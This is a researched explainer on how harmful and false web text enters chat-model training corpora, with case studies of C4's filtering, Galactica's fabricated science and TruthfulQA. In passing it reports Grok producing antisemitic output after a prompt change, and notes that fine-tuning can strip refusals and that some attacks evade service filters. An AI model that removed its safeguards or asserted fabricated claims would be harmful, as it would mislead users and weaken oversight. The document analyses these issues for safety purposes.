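# Dangerous and False Text in the Training Data of Chat Models

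## How text from the web ends up in a chat model, and which of it is dangerous

A chat model is a program that answers questions and writes text on request; ChatGPT is the best-known example. Its developer first trains it to predict what comes next in a pre-training corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of words. Most of that text comes from the open web, which has bomb recipes, racist forums, state propaganda and fake cures as well as encyclopedias, court opinions and chemistry lectures. A developer who copies the web in bulk gets all of it unless somebody removes the bad parts, a step called data filtering. Developers disagree about how much to filter, partly because the same text is often both dangerous and useful.

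### From a web page to an answer

In January 2020, during Australia's bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. The police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they alleged were deliberately lit (Tian and Rizoiu, *Misinformation Without Triggers*, 2026). Suppose a blogger copied the false claim onto an ordinary web page.

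The page first goes to Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Its crawler copies a page whether or not the contents are true. Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the crawler ran for two weeks and captured 2.16 billion pages from 41.4 million hosts, including 668 million addresses it had never visited before. Common Crawl reports that its November 2026 release holds 2.2 billion pages.

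Most developers publish little about what they do with such an archive. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, is an exception. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a count for nearly every step. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. It used a blocklist of web addresses to remove known spam and adult sites, then simple rules to drop pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A classifier, a small model that scores or labels documents, identified each page's language so that the institute could keep only English pages. After these steps, 38.8 billion documents remained.

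The team then removed duplicates. Exact copies made up 67% of the pool and near-copies 23% of what remained, and after a last pass for repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents were left. The usual reasons for deduplicating, given in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), are that heavy duplication makes models worse and makes them memorise more. It also somewhat reduces how often a viral rumour appears in the data. A thousand identical posts become one, but if a thousand bloggers retold the story in their own words, all thousand documents probably remain.

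Ettinger and colleagues then sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. Their quality classifier used chat data and plain-language explanations as its examples of good text, so it gives high grades to pages that resemble helpful explanations, which can include fluent pages that are false. The final mix came to 5.93 trillion tokens (the words or parts of words that a model reads), 76% of it from Common Crawl. The arson page would be in that mix unless it got a poor grade.

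Other developers screen more directly for content. The pipeline in *AICC* (2025) uses blocklists of web addresses and keywords as a safety filter, and the one in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) has a classifier for sensitive content. Neither kind of filter checks whether a claim is true. Some processing may strengthen a false claim. For the model that *K2-V2* (2025) describes, a smaller model wrote questions and answers about each selected page and attached them to the end of it. The developers checked 8,000 documents, but only for whether the page supported the pairs, and on average it supported over 95% of them. A pair that asked how many arsonists the police arrested and answered 183 would count as supported, because it repeats the false claim on the arson page.

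Pre-training on the finished corpus takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of text, here examples of the wanted behaviour, and rewards the answers that people prefer. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, is part of post-training. The developer then puts the model inside a service with a chat window and, often, filters on its inputs and outputs.

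Tian and Rizoiu further trained an existing model, Qwen3.5, on text that included 100 passages with the false arson story. They did this in three runs and gave each resulting model twelve requests about the fires, ten of which never mentioned arson. The models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Some answers left out the number 183 but still asserted the arrests. Results varied a good deal between runs (5, 2 and 8 answers out of 12), and the false passages made up 1.76% of the training text, a far larger share than one rumour would have in a web corpus. The experiment shows that false text in training can lead to false answers, but it gives little idea of how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

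### Why prediction teaches facts, styles and errors alike

In pre-training, the model gets a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to lower a single number, which *PretrainRL* (2026) writes as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\, \theta)$$

Here $x$ is a text from the corpus $\mathcal{D}$, $x_i$ is its $i$-th token and $x_{<i}$ is everything before that token. The loss falls when the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true or decent. A model must have learned a fact to complete "the capital of Australia is", and a style to continue a romantic poem or a racist rant. When a page states a popular misconception, the loss is lower if the model predicts the misconception.

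*TruthfulQA* (2021), an early test of this effect, introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that the training text makes likely. It also argued that bigger models should produce more of them, because they fit the training text better.

But cleaning the corpus would not remove every error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) agree that base models may replicate mistakes in their training text, but prove that pre-training produces errors even when the text has none. Their example is birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in a corpus appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. A chatbot's false statement is therefore weak evidence that somebody published it.

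Models tend to prefer the correct answer to a question even when their training data contains contradictory ones, as *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers a partial explanation, which is that false claims tend to appear together. In a collection of news articles with fact labels on each event, about 2% of the mentions were definitely false, and two false ones turned up in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that keeps track of how reliable a page has been so far will therefore predict the rest of it better. It is unclear how far this preference for the truth goes. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pre-training,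 the models swung back and forth between tracking what is true and tracking what sounds true.

### The categories of concern

Law differs a great deal between countries, so the third column below gives only the usual position.

| Category | How it does harm through a model | Usually lawful to possess or publish? | Legitimate text that resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for bombs, other weapons and crime | Supplies an attacker with knowledge he lacks, or helps him past a mistake | Often lawful in the United States unless the publisher intends a crime; British terrorism law can punish possession alone | Chemistry textbooks, virology papers, security research |
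| Hateful and extremist text | The model abuses its users, or writes propaganda for a recruiter | Possession mostly lawful; many European countries punish publishing incitement to hatred, while US law protects most of it | Histories, court records, novels, research on extremism |
| Political falsehood | Misleads voters; gives propagandists cheap text | Mostly lawful in democracies, apart from defamation and some election rules; some states punish "false news" | Satire, opinion, fact-checks that quote the claim |
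| Scientific and medical falsehood | A reader follows bad advice or relies on a false finding | Mostly lawful, except in selling a product | Outdated papers, minority hypotheses, fiction |
| Sexual abuse material | Helps offenders produce more and injures victims again | Images of child abuse are illegal almost everywhere; the law on written accounts varies | Survivors' testimony, medical and legal texts, sex education |
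| Private data | The model gives a stranger someone's address or health record | Privacy law often restricts collecting and publishing it | Biographies, public registers, authors' details on papers |

CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) are the part of the table's weapons category that worries governments most. Toxic text is hateful, abusive or obscene language. Misinformation is any false claim, and disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads on purpose.

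The law is a poor guide to which text a developer should remove. Most of this material is lawful to publish somewhere, which is one reason crawlers find it, and societies disagree about where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins, as Ball and Hackemann (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper on how censors could use AI safety methods. Wording is not much better. When Ettinger and colleagues looked for private data in academic PDFs, they found that a conference paper and a bank statement can contain the same name and employer. They instead judged whether each type of document was meant for the public, and removed 4.9% of the PDFs at that step. Filtering the whole web for hate or weapons requires that kind of judgement billions of times. Later measurements of C4, a cleaned corpus, show how much unwanted text can remain after filtering.

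### Recall, imitation and repetition

A model can recall a dangerous fact. This matters mainly when the user means harm and the fact is hard to find, hard to understand without help, or precise, since a roughly correct version is often useless.

A model can imitate a hateful style without precise knowledge if it has the tendency and something triggers it. In 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust's death toll after an update added an instruction to be more "politically incorrect". Ball and Hackemann trace the change to its system prompt, the hidden standing instructions that a service gives its model. An instruction that short could hardly have taught the model antisemitism, so the model presumably learned it in training.

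A model can repeat a false claim, as in the bushfire experiment, even when the user asks an innocent question and nobody intends harm. Refusal training is a bad fit for this problem because no model should decline a request like "summarise the fires". One document can also do harm in more than one way. A model trained on an antisemitic pamphlet, for example, may imitate its style or repeat its false claims.

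### Where a developer can act

Ball and Hackemann distinguish three places to intervene. They call the effect on the model fundamental when the intervention is in the corpus, persistent when it is in post-training and superficial when it is in the running service.

Filtering the corpus is the most fundamental intervention because a model cannot reproduce information it never saw, unless later training or the user supplies it. It is also the most expensive to reverse, since the developer may have to retrain the model from the start. Bengio and colleagues list practical problems with filtering: cost, classifier errors, the many languages of the web, cultural bias, and the fact that harmfulness depends on context. Filtering does not affect text that a user pastes into the chat or a search tool fetches. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that it works better on knowledge than on tendencies such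 as toxicity.

Post-training changes how the model behaves but may leave the underlying knowledge in place. It does reduce some errors from the corpus, and Kalai and colleagues mention conspiracy theories and common misconceptions among them. The refusals it produces are imperfect. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Further fine-tuning can also remove the model's refusals, which matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their parameters.

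Once a chat model is in service, the developer can rewrite its system prompt in minutes or add a classifier that blocks bad messages. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks get past them. Ball and Hackemann stress that filters don't change the model's knowledge or tendencies. Filters also protect only people who use the developer's own service, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. Bengio and colleagues suggest layering safeguards for this reason.

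### The case for broad data

The simplest reason not to filter heavily is that people use chat models for all kinds of tasks, and a model trained on a narrow corpus can do less. The corpus in *K2-V2* includes 203 billion words of Arabic, along with court opinions, patents, medical papers, parliamentary debates and the chat logs of Linux users, and an overly cautious filter could damage much of this. The loss would be greatest for languages with little text. Bengio and colleagues report that models already perform worse in these languages, and some researchers have found that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in them, so removing text for safety could make chatbots more dangerous for some users.

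A model also needs some familiarity with harmful text to moderate a forum, rebut a conspiracy theory or notice that a request is sinister. *Deep Ignorance* cites two earlier experiments in which developers filtered out toxic and other harmful text and then gave the models safety training. The filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. The proposed explanation is that a model has to "understand" harmful behaviour to resist it. This is still a hypothesis, and *Deep Ignorance* applies it only to a model's tendencies, so it gives no reason to keep the details of a weapon in the training data.

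The hardest problem is dual-use text, which serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Virology papers are the standard example. Bengio and colleagues note that training on them might make a model more helpful for dangerous biology, but vaccine researchers need the same papers. A corpus filter runs before the model has any users, so it cannot block harmful uses of the papers while allowing legitimate ones. Safeguards added in post-training or in the running service can at least respond to the particular request.

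Ball and Hackemann also worry about political censorship. A keyword list that removes bomb recipes from the training data can also remove accounts of a massacre. The great advantage of corpus filtering for safety is that it affects what the model learns, which also makes it useful to a censor.

Together, these arguments are strong for hateful and political text, where people disagree about what is acceptable and a model needs to recognize such text. They are weaker for narrow technical knowledge that few people need. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that dual-use text is hard to filter well, but still considers filtering safer while post-training safeguards remain weak. It suggests that a developer could give the public a filtered model, then train the dual-use material back in at reasonable cost to make a full model for trusted users. This only works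 while the developer keeps the full model's parameters private.

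## C4, 2019: a cleaned web corpus and what stayed in it

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages that Google built in 2019 to train its T5 language model. Google published its cleaning rules, and other developers have since reused the corpus. Outside researchers have searched it and counted its contents, documenting in unusual detail what a simple filter removes from web text and what it leaves.

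### The cleaning rules

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, started with the text of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Most of it was menus, error messages, duplicates and gibberish, so they applied these rules:

- Keep only lines that end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark.
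- Drop pages with fewer than five sentences and lines with fewer than three words.
- Drop any page that contains a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words".
- Drop any line with the word "Javascript", because many pages carry a warning to switch it on.
- Drop any page with "lorem ipsum", the dummy text that designers use as filler.
- Drop any page with a curly bracket, which is common in program code and rare in prose.
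- If the same three sentences in a row occur more than once in the corpus, keep one copy.
- Drop any page that a language detector rates less than 99% likely to be English.

The filtering left about 750 gigabytes of text. Only the bad-words rule relates to harm, and Raffel and colleagues gave a practical reason for it. They listed offensive language, along with placeholder text and source code, as material unlikely to help with tasks such as translation and summarising.

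C4's rules differ a lot in how much text they remove. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) tested several of them separately on the same snapshot while building FineWeb, a newer corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The punctuation rule removed around 30% of the tokens, and the curly-bracket rule removed 2.8%.

The word list came from Shutterstock, a stock photo company, which wrote it to keep certain words out of its search suggestions. In *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company gives its test for including a word, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and admits that the answer is subjective. The test makes sense for search suggestions, which users see without asking for them, but much less sense for whole documents. Because "sex" is on the list, a single use of the word removed a page of any length.

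### What the blocklist removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version built without the bad-words blocklist. That version has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, while C4 has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The blocklist removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged roughly 1,400 tokens and the remaining pages about 430, presumably because a longer page has more chances to include a listed word.

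To see what these pages were about, the team used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the sampled pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics.

Dodge and colleagues also asked which groups of people the rule affected most. They searched for 22 patterns of words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and for each one computed the pointwise mutual information between a mention and a removal:

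$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{mention and removal})}{P(\text{mention})\,P(\text{removal})}$$

The value is above zero when the blocklist removes pages containing the term more often than pages in general. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest values. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. In that small sample most removals were correct, but the blocklist also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

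The differences between dialects were larger. Using a model that predicts a text's dialect from its vocabulary, the team estimated that the blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4's pages. These figures imply a share of only about 0.1% before the blocklist, so the dialect was already very scarce. It isn't clear why. The dialect model was trained on tweets and may fail to recognise the dialect on ordinary web pages.

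Dodge and colleagues recommended against using any blocklist to filter web corpora. Meta later cited a similar concern, that filtering could erase groups of people from the data, as a reason for keeping hateful text in Llama 2's corpus.

The blocklist also missed unfavourable slant, which can build up over thousands of newspaper articles without a single slur. Dodge and colleagues looked at the emotional words in paragraphs that mention Jewish or Arab people, and found that 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" but only 65.7% near "Arab". A question-answering model derived from T5 showed a bias in the same direction when it had to choose, for example, whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. The researchers say they did not show that the slant in the corpus caused the model's bias.

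In *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues measured toxic text in C4 in two ways. A word list from earlier research, different from C4's blocklist, matched 0.01% of the documents, while a classifier flagged 5.75%. In OSCAR, a web corpus whose makers did not filter by keyword, the two methods gave similar figures, 8.97% and 9.58%. C4's blocklist had evidently removed offensive words much more thoroughly than toxic text in general. The 5.75% figure probably overestimates the share of hateful pages. The classifier flagged a whole document if it rated one sentence toxic, and it also flagged 9.56% of a collection of scientific papers.

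### Which sites remained

In April 2023 *The Washington Post* published an analysis of where C4's text comes from, using a copy that the Allen Institute for AI had re-created. Two of the journalists describe their method in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart*. They began with the 1,000 largest domains, found that these held only 8% of the tokens, and then asked the institute for all 15.7 million domains. They merged the mobile and foreign-language versions of each site and ranked the sites by number of tokens.

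Gizmodo's *Meta's AI Is Partially Trained on Breitbart and Russia Today, Study Finds* reports that Google Patents supplied the most text, with 0.46% of C4's tokens, followed by Wikipedia with 0.19%. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and Breitbart, a hard-right American news site, were in the top 200 sites. Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, ranked 27,505th. Gizmodo puts 4chan, an anonymous message board, at 484,297th. Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment campaigns, supplied 0.00004% of the tokens.

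Such a percentage is hard to picture, so it helps to turn it into an amount:

$$0.00004\% \times 156\ \text{billion} = (4 \times 10^{-7}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{11}) \approx 62{,}000\ \text{tokens}$$

Elazar and colleagues, who split text into tokens differently, counted 153.6 billion tokens in C4, which gives 61,000 for the harassment forum. Rounding in the percentage matters more, since the true number could be anywhere from about 55,000 to 70,000. That is the length of a short novel, or about 150 pages of C4's average size. Willison (2023), a programmer, looked up his own blog and found 189,767 tokens, about three times as many as the forum.

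Kiwi Farms is a very small part of C4, and its 62,000 tokens seem unlikely to noticeably change how a model writes. But the same share of a 15-trillion-token corpus would be 6 million tokens. For some kinds of text, share is the wrong measure, because a usable set of weapon instructions could take up far less space than a short novel.

A site's rank also doesn't show what its text is about. An RT football report counts the same as an RT article about Ukraine, and any Stormfront text that remained contained no word from Shutterstock's list. The *Post*'s reporters found 72,000 mentions of "swastika", which must include history lessons as well as neo-Nazi pages.

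A site's place in C4 is also weak evidence about any particular chatbot. C4 made up 15% of the training data of LLaMA, Meta's model of February 2023, and 12.5% of that of LaMDA, the model behind Google's Bard, according to Gizmodo. A site missing from C4 could still have been in the 67% of LLaMA's data that came from other Common Crawl snapshots. The *Post*'s headline mentioned ChatGPT, but OpenAI had published nothing about what GPT-4 was trained on, so the ranking is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's models.

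Sometimes one can test a model directly. For DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, took a large Meta base model, Llama 3.1 405B, and gave it the opening of an RT article from January 2023 that made a false claim about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The same test recovered nothing from Reliable Russian News, another Russian propaganda site, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. (By November 2025 it also held about 40,000 English articles from the newer Pravda network.)

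Word-for-word recall is strong evidence that a text was in the training data. Failure to recall it is weaker evidence that it was absent, because a model can learn a claim without memorising any one article. Even perfect recall in a base model does not show whether the chatbot would repeat the claim to users after post-training.

### Measuring hate and sexual content page by page

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, classified pages instead of sites. They took a random 1% of the files in Common Crawl's late-2020 release, filtered the pages by language, and ran three hate-speech detectors over the remaining 5.8 million. HateSonar, a simple statistical model, flagged 4.02% of the pages. DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24%. A list of hateful words and phrases flagged 17.78% with a threshold of one match per page, 6.38% with a threshold of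 three, and 1.16% with a threshold of ten.

The three detectors produced similar headline figures but often flagged different content. The list picked up racial slurs, HateSonar also caught debates about racial supremacy, and many of DELIMIT's hits were pornographic pages that mentioned violence against ethnic groups. For sexual content the researchers had only a word list, which matched 2.36% of pages at least once and 0.73% at least ten times.

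Luccioni and Viviano also tested a common quality filter. It uses a small language model trained on good text, here Wikipedia, to measure each page's perplexity, or how badly the model predicts the page's wording. They sorted their pages by perplexity into three equal groups. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 1.98% of the worst group and only 0.08% of the best, so the filter was good at finding pornography. It was nearly useless for finding hate, since DELIMIT flagged 5.77% of the best group and 5.66% of the worst.

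Detectors of this kind have trouble telling an attack from a report of one. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, tried to solve this by giving each page one of three labels for each of five harms. "Safe" pages have nothing to do with the harm, "topical" pages discuss it neutrally, as a news report or a clinical guide does, and "toxic" pages promote it or help someone carry it out. The five harms are hate and violence, ideological harm (which includes misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm.

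The Microsoft team used a long prompt to have OpenAI's GPT-4o assign the labels. To check the method, two experts labelled 491 web pages by hand. They agreed with 87% of GPT-4o's toxic labels (its precision), and GPT-4o found 79% of the pages they considered toxic (its recall). Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, found only 51% of those pages. GPT-4o's recall was highest for sexual content (87%) and lowest for ideological harm (57%) and for hate and violence (61%).

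Running GPT-4o over a whole corpus would cost too much, so the researchers used its labels on 253,000 pages to train a much smaller classifier, HarmFormer. It has a precision of 88% and a recall of 81% for toxic pages overall, but only 59% and 44% for hate and violence. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels rather than with human judgement, so HarmFormer's real error rates could be higher.

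The team ran the GPT-4o prompt on a million pages from each source to get the shares below. A page can count toward more than one harm.

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
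| All toxic | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| All topical | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The share of toxic pages in C4 is about half that in Common Crawl, and most of the difference is sexual content. Mendu and colleagues write that FineWeb also filters by keyword, but Penedo and colleagues describe only a blocklist of adult web addresses, which would help explain why more sexual text got through in FineWeb. The cleaned corpora have a larger share of ideological harm than the raw web because cleaning removed many shopping pages and other clutter, so news and opinion, good and bad, make up more of what is left.

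These numbers call for some caution. The experts' 491 pages were chosen to be difficult, and up to a third were toxic. Nearly every page on the real web is harmless, so if the prompt wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless pages, false alarms would account for almost half of C4's 2.1%.

Luccioni and Viviano's detectors found hate on 4% to 6% of Common Crawl's pages, while Mendu and colleagues found toxic hate and violence on 0.2%. The two teams used different samples, but a gap of twenty times or more must come mostly from what they counted as hate and how well their tools could recognise it. Both sets of figures are best used for comparing corpora under one method, since neither is a reliable measure of how much hate there is on the web.

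Both teams also worked with single languages or filtered samples, and pollution may look quite different elsewhere. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 11 open Chinese corpora and found that pollution was widespread but very uneven across them.

### Why a word list misses calm instructions and fluent propaganda

A word list only checks whether a page contains certain words. This works fairly well for pornography because pornographic pages usually contain obscene words. Bomb instructions can be written without obscene words, in the vocabulary of a chemistry lesson or a repair manual, and the danger lies in how the steps fit together. In the table above, toxic pages about illegal activities are almost as common in C4 as in Common Crawl. A developer could add words like "explosive" to the list, but the filter would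 then remove mining regulations, war histories and news reports, just as it removed medical pages for the word "sex".

A word list can't identify false claims in propaganda because it checks only the words, not whether the sentence matches the facts. "Police arrested 183 arsonists" and "police charged 24 people" use much the same vocabulary. The blogger's false page about the Australian bushfires would pass all of C4's rules if it was long enough and in proper sentences, while a rape survivor's testimony could easily fail. RT's high rank is unsurprising, since newsrooms produce long, correctly punctuated articles without swearing, which is what the rules select for.

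Newer quality filters have a similar weakness, in that they can recognise nonsense but not well-formed text that is wrong. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested whether filters remove the output of tools that website owners use to sabotage AI crawlers. Nepenthes traps crawlers in a maze of junk pages, and only 3.0% of its archived pages survived FineWeb's filters. Poison Fountain supplies code that looks normal but often contains errors, and 93.6% of that code survived the filters designed for StarCoder2, a code-writing model.

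One alternative is to look at where a page comes from. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter that checks web addresses against a blocklist of 4.6 million domains before it processes any text. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, used addresses to find state media in FineWeb and its multilingual sister corpus. State outlets supplied 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, down from a peak of 0.6% in 2017. But the share of those state-media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control, rather than independent public broadcasters like the BBC, rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the recent jump to independent publishers blocking crawlers. State media make up a large share of the pages in some smaller languages. They account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and more than half of those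 come from government-controlled outlets.

A word list could not have produced these figures, which rely on web addresses, but an address doesn't show whether a given article is false. Removing every state-controlled outlet would delete weather reports along with propaganda, and would remove about a tenth of the Uyghur text. It would also miss an RT article copied onto a blog.

Weapon instructions are harder to count than state media because they have no typical web address and are probably very rare. None of Mendu and colleagues' five categories counts them separately. If one page in ten million had usable instructions, C4 would contain about 36 such pages. But a random sample of a million pages, the size Mendu and colleagues used, would have a 90% chance of containing none.

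## Galactica, November 2022: false science from a corpus of science

Meta trained Galactica, a language model for scientists, on sources it had picked in advance, whereas C4's makers started with the whole web and removed what they didn't want. Meta put a public demo online on 15 November 2022 and took it down two days later, after users had posted fluent articles that cited nonexistent papers. A model can state false science because it repeats an error in its data or because it invents a claim that no document made. Filtering can help with repeated errors but does little about invented claims, which seem to be most of what Galactica's users encountered.

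### A hand-picked corpus

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Galactica* that models trained on uncurated text may mirror its misinformation, which is a particular problem in science. Their corpus had 106 billion tokens, about two thirds the size of C4. Papers supplied 83% of it. Most of the rest was academic code, reference works such as Wikipedia and open textbooks, and databases of chemical compounds and proteins. Common Crawl supplied only 1%, and most of those pages came from 200 sites that the team had approved by hand.

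About 40 million of the 48 million papers Meta advertised were only abstracts, which the team used where it had no open full text. For papers from Semantic Scholar, a large academic index, the team excluded whole fields, including psychology, economics, history and sociology, over "quality concerns". It also excluded journals from this source whose papers averaged less than one citation each. Filtering by field and journal does not test whether a paper's findings are right.

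Taylor and colleagues promised a model that could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge" and write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes. Galactica did well on some tests. It reproduced 68.2% of a set of equations, compared with 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3, and it favoured stereotyped sentences less often (60.5% of the time against 67.2%, where an unbiased model would score 50%). So the choice of data did affect what the model could reproduce and how it wrote. The researchers also warned that models can blend facts and that any product would need a way to verify the model's output, but the demo had none.

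### Two days online

Visitors to the demo could request articles, lecture notes and answers to questions. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) describes errors that only an expert would catch, such as wrong dates and animal names. One user got an encyclopedia entry on a made-up paper called "The benefits of eating crushed glass". Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked about subjects he knew and found every answer wrong or biased, though it "sounded right and authoritative". According to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*, some references credited real researchers with papers that did not exist. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reports that the psychologist Gary Marcus judged 85% of an article about himself to be false. Critics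 chose which examples to post, so these cases can't be used to estimate an error rate.

The demo also failed on some ordinary requests. The computer scientist Willie Agnew got no results for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS", which Vice attributes to automatic filters. If that is right, Meta repeated the mistake of C4's blocklist, but in the live demo rather than in the training data.

Meta thanked users for their feedback and said it had "paused" the demo. The models stayed available to researchers. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, blamed people who had fun by "casually misusing it", and compared Galactica to a driving assistant, which helps drivers but doesn't replace them. A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of AI research, gave a fuller explanation in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). She said Meta had wanted to keep people from being misled, and had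 misjudged what they would expect of a research project. She added that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training data.

She may be right, but a lower error rate does not help much if readers can't find the errors. Two researchers who tried the model on their own fields made this point in The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. Galactica used the right jargon but mixed up the details of related algorithms, and an explanation that readers must already be experts to check is of no use to them.

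### Repeated errors and invented ones

After the demo closed, the blog AI Weirdness tested a smaller version of Galactica that Meta had left open to download. The model gave 28 as the number of giraffes that have flown on lunar missions and 1.39 watts as the record output of a laser made of cotton balls. Presumably no paper reported either figure. Those were trick questions, but the model also got an ordinary one wrong. It gave the number of times the New Horizons spacecraft has flown past Pluto as 17 instead of one.

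Other answers are harder to classify. When the blogger asked which vaccine had undergone insufficient clinical trials, the model's output was Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. The answer may have come from training text about vaccine rumours, or the model may just have completed a question that presupposed some vaccine had been insufficiently tested. Someone would have to search the corpus to find out.

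Taylor and colleagues had themselves measured the invention of citations in an appendix. They trained a mid-sized test model and had it name the paper that introduced each of 1,705 machine-learning methods. Then they grouped the results by how often the corpus cited the right paper.

| Citations of the right paper in the corpus | Correct | Invented paper | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8% | 54.5% | 31.7% |
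| 10–24 | 43.0% | 15.8% | 41.2% |
| 100–499 | 64.6% | 8.3% | 27.1% |
| 500 or more | 78.6% | 0.0% | 21.4% |

The corpus contained at least one citation of each of these papers, but the model made up more than half of its answers about the least-cited ones. This fits the proof by Kalai and colleagues about facts that appear only once in training data.

When the team replaced the titles in citations with alphanumeric codes, invented papers in the top row fell to 3.5%, but 94.7% of the answers pointed to the wrong paper and only 1.8% were correct. Most of those wrong attributions were probably also invented, meaning that they appeared in no document.

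A filter can't remove a false claim that the model makes up, because the claim is in no document. Filtering might even make such claims more common. If a filter deletes most of the pages that mention an obscure finding, the finding moves towards the top row of the table, where the model guesses most.

### TruthfulQA and popular misconceptions

The best-known test for repeated errors is *TruthfulQA*, which researchers at Oxford and OpenAI published in 2021. It has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. One is whether coughing can stop a heart attack, which it can't. The researchers first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model and threw out those it reliably got right. They kept 437, then wrote another 380 similar questions without testing them first.

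An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" passed. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The gap was wider for answers that were both truthful and informative, with the model at 21% and the person at 87%. The human scores come from one participant who answered 250 of the questions, so they are only a rough benchmark.

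Surprisingly, larger models did worse. With a standard prompt, the share of truthful answers fell from 37.0% for the smallest GPT-3 to 20.4% for the largest. When the researchers asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck, while the smallest model's was a harmless remark about glass. They attributed the decline to imitative falsehoods, which they expected to increase with model size.

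The researchers had selected many of the questions because the largest GPT-3 answered them wrongly, which could have explained the decline. But a separate family of models, which had played no part in the selection, showed the same decline. When the researchers changed a few words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the phrasing was not the main problem.

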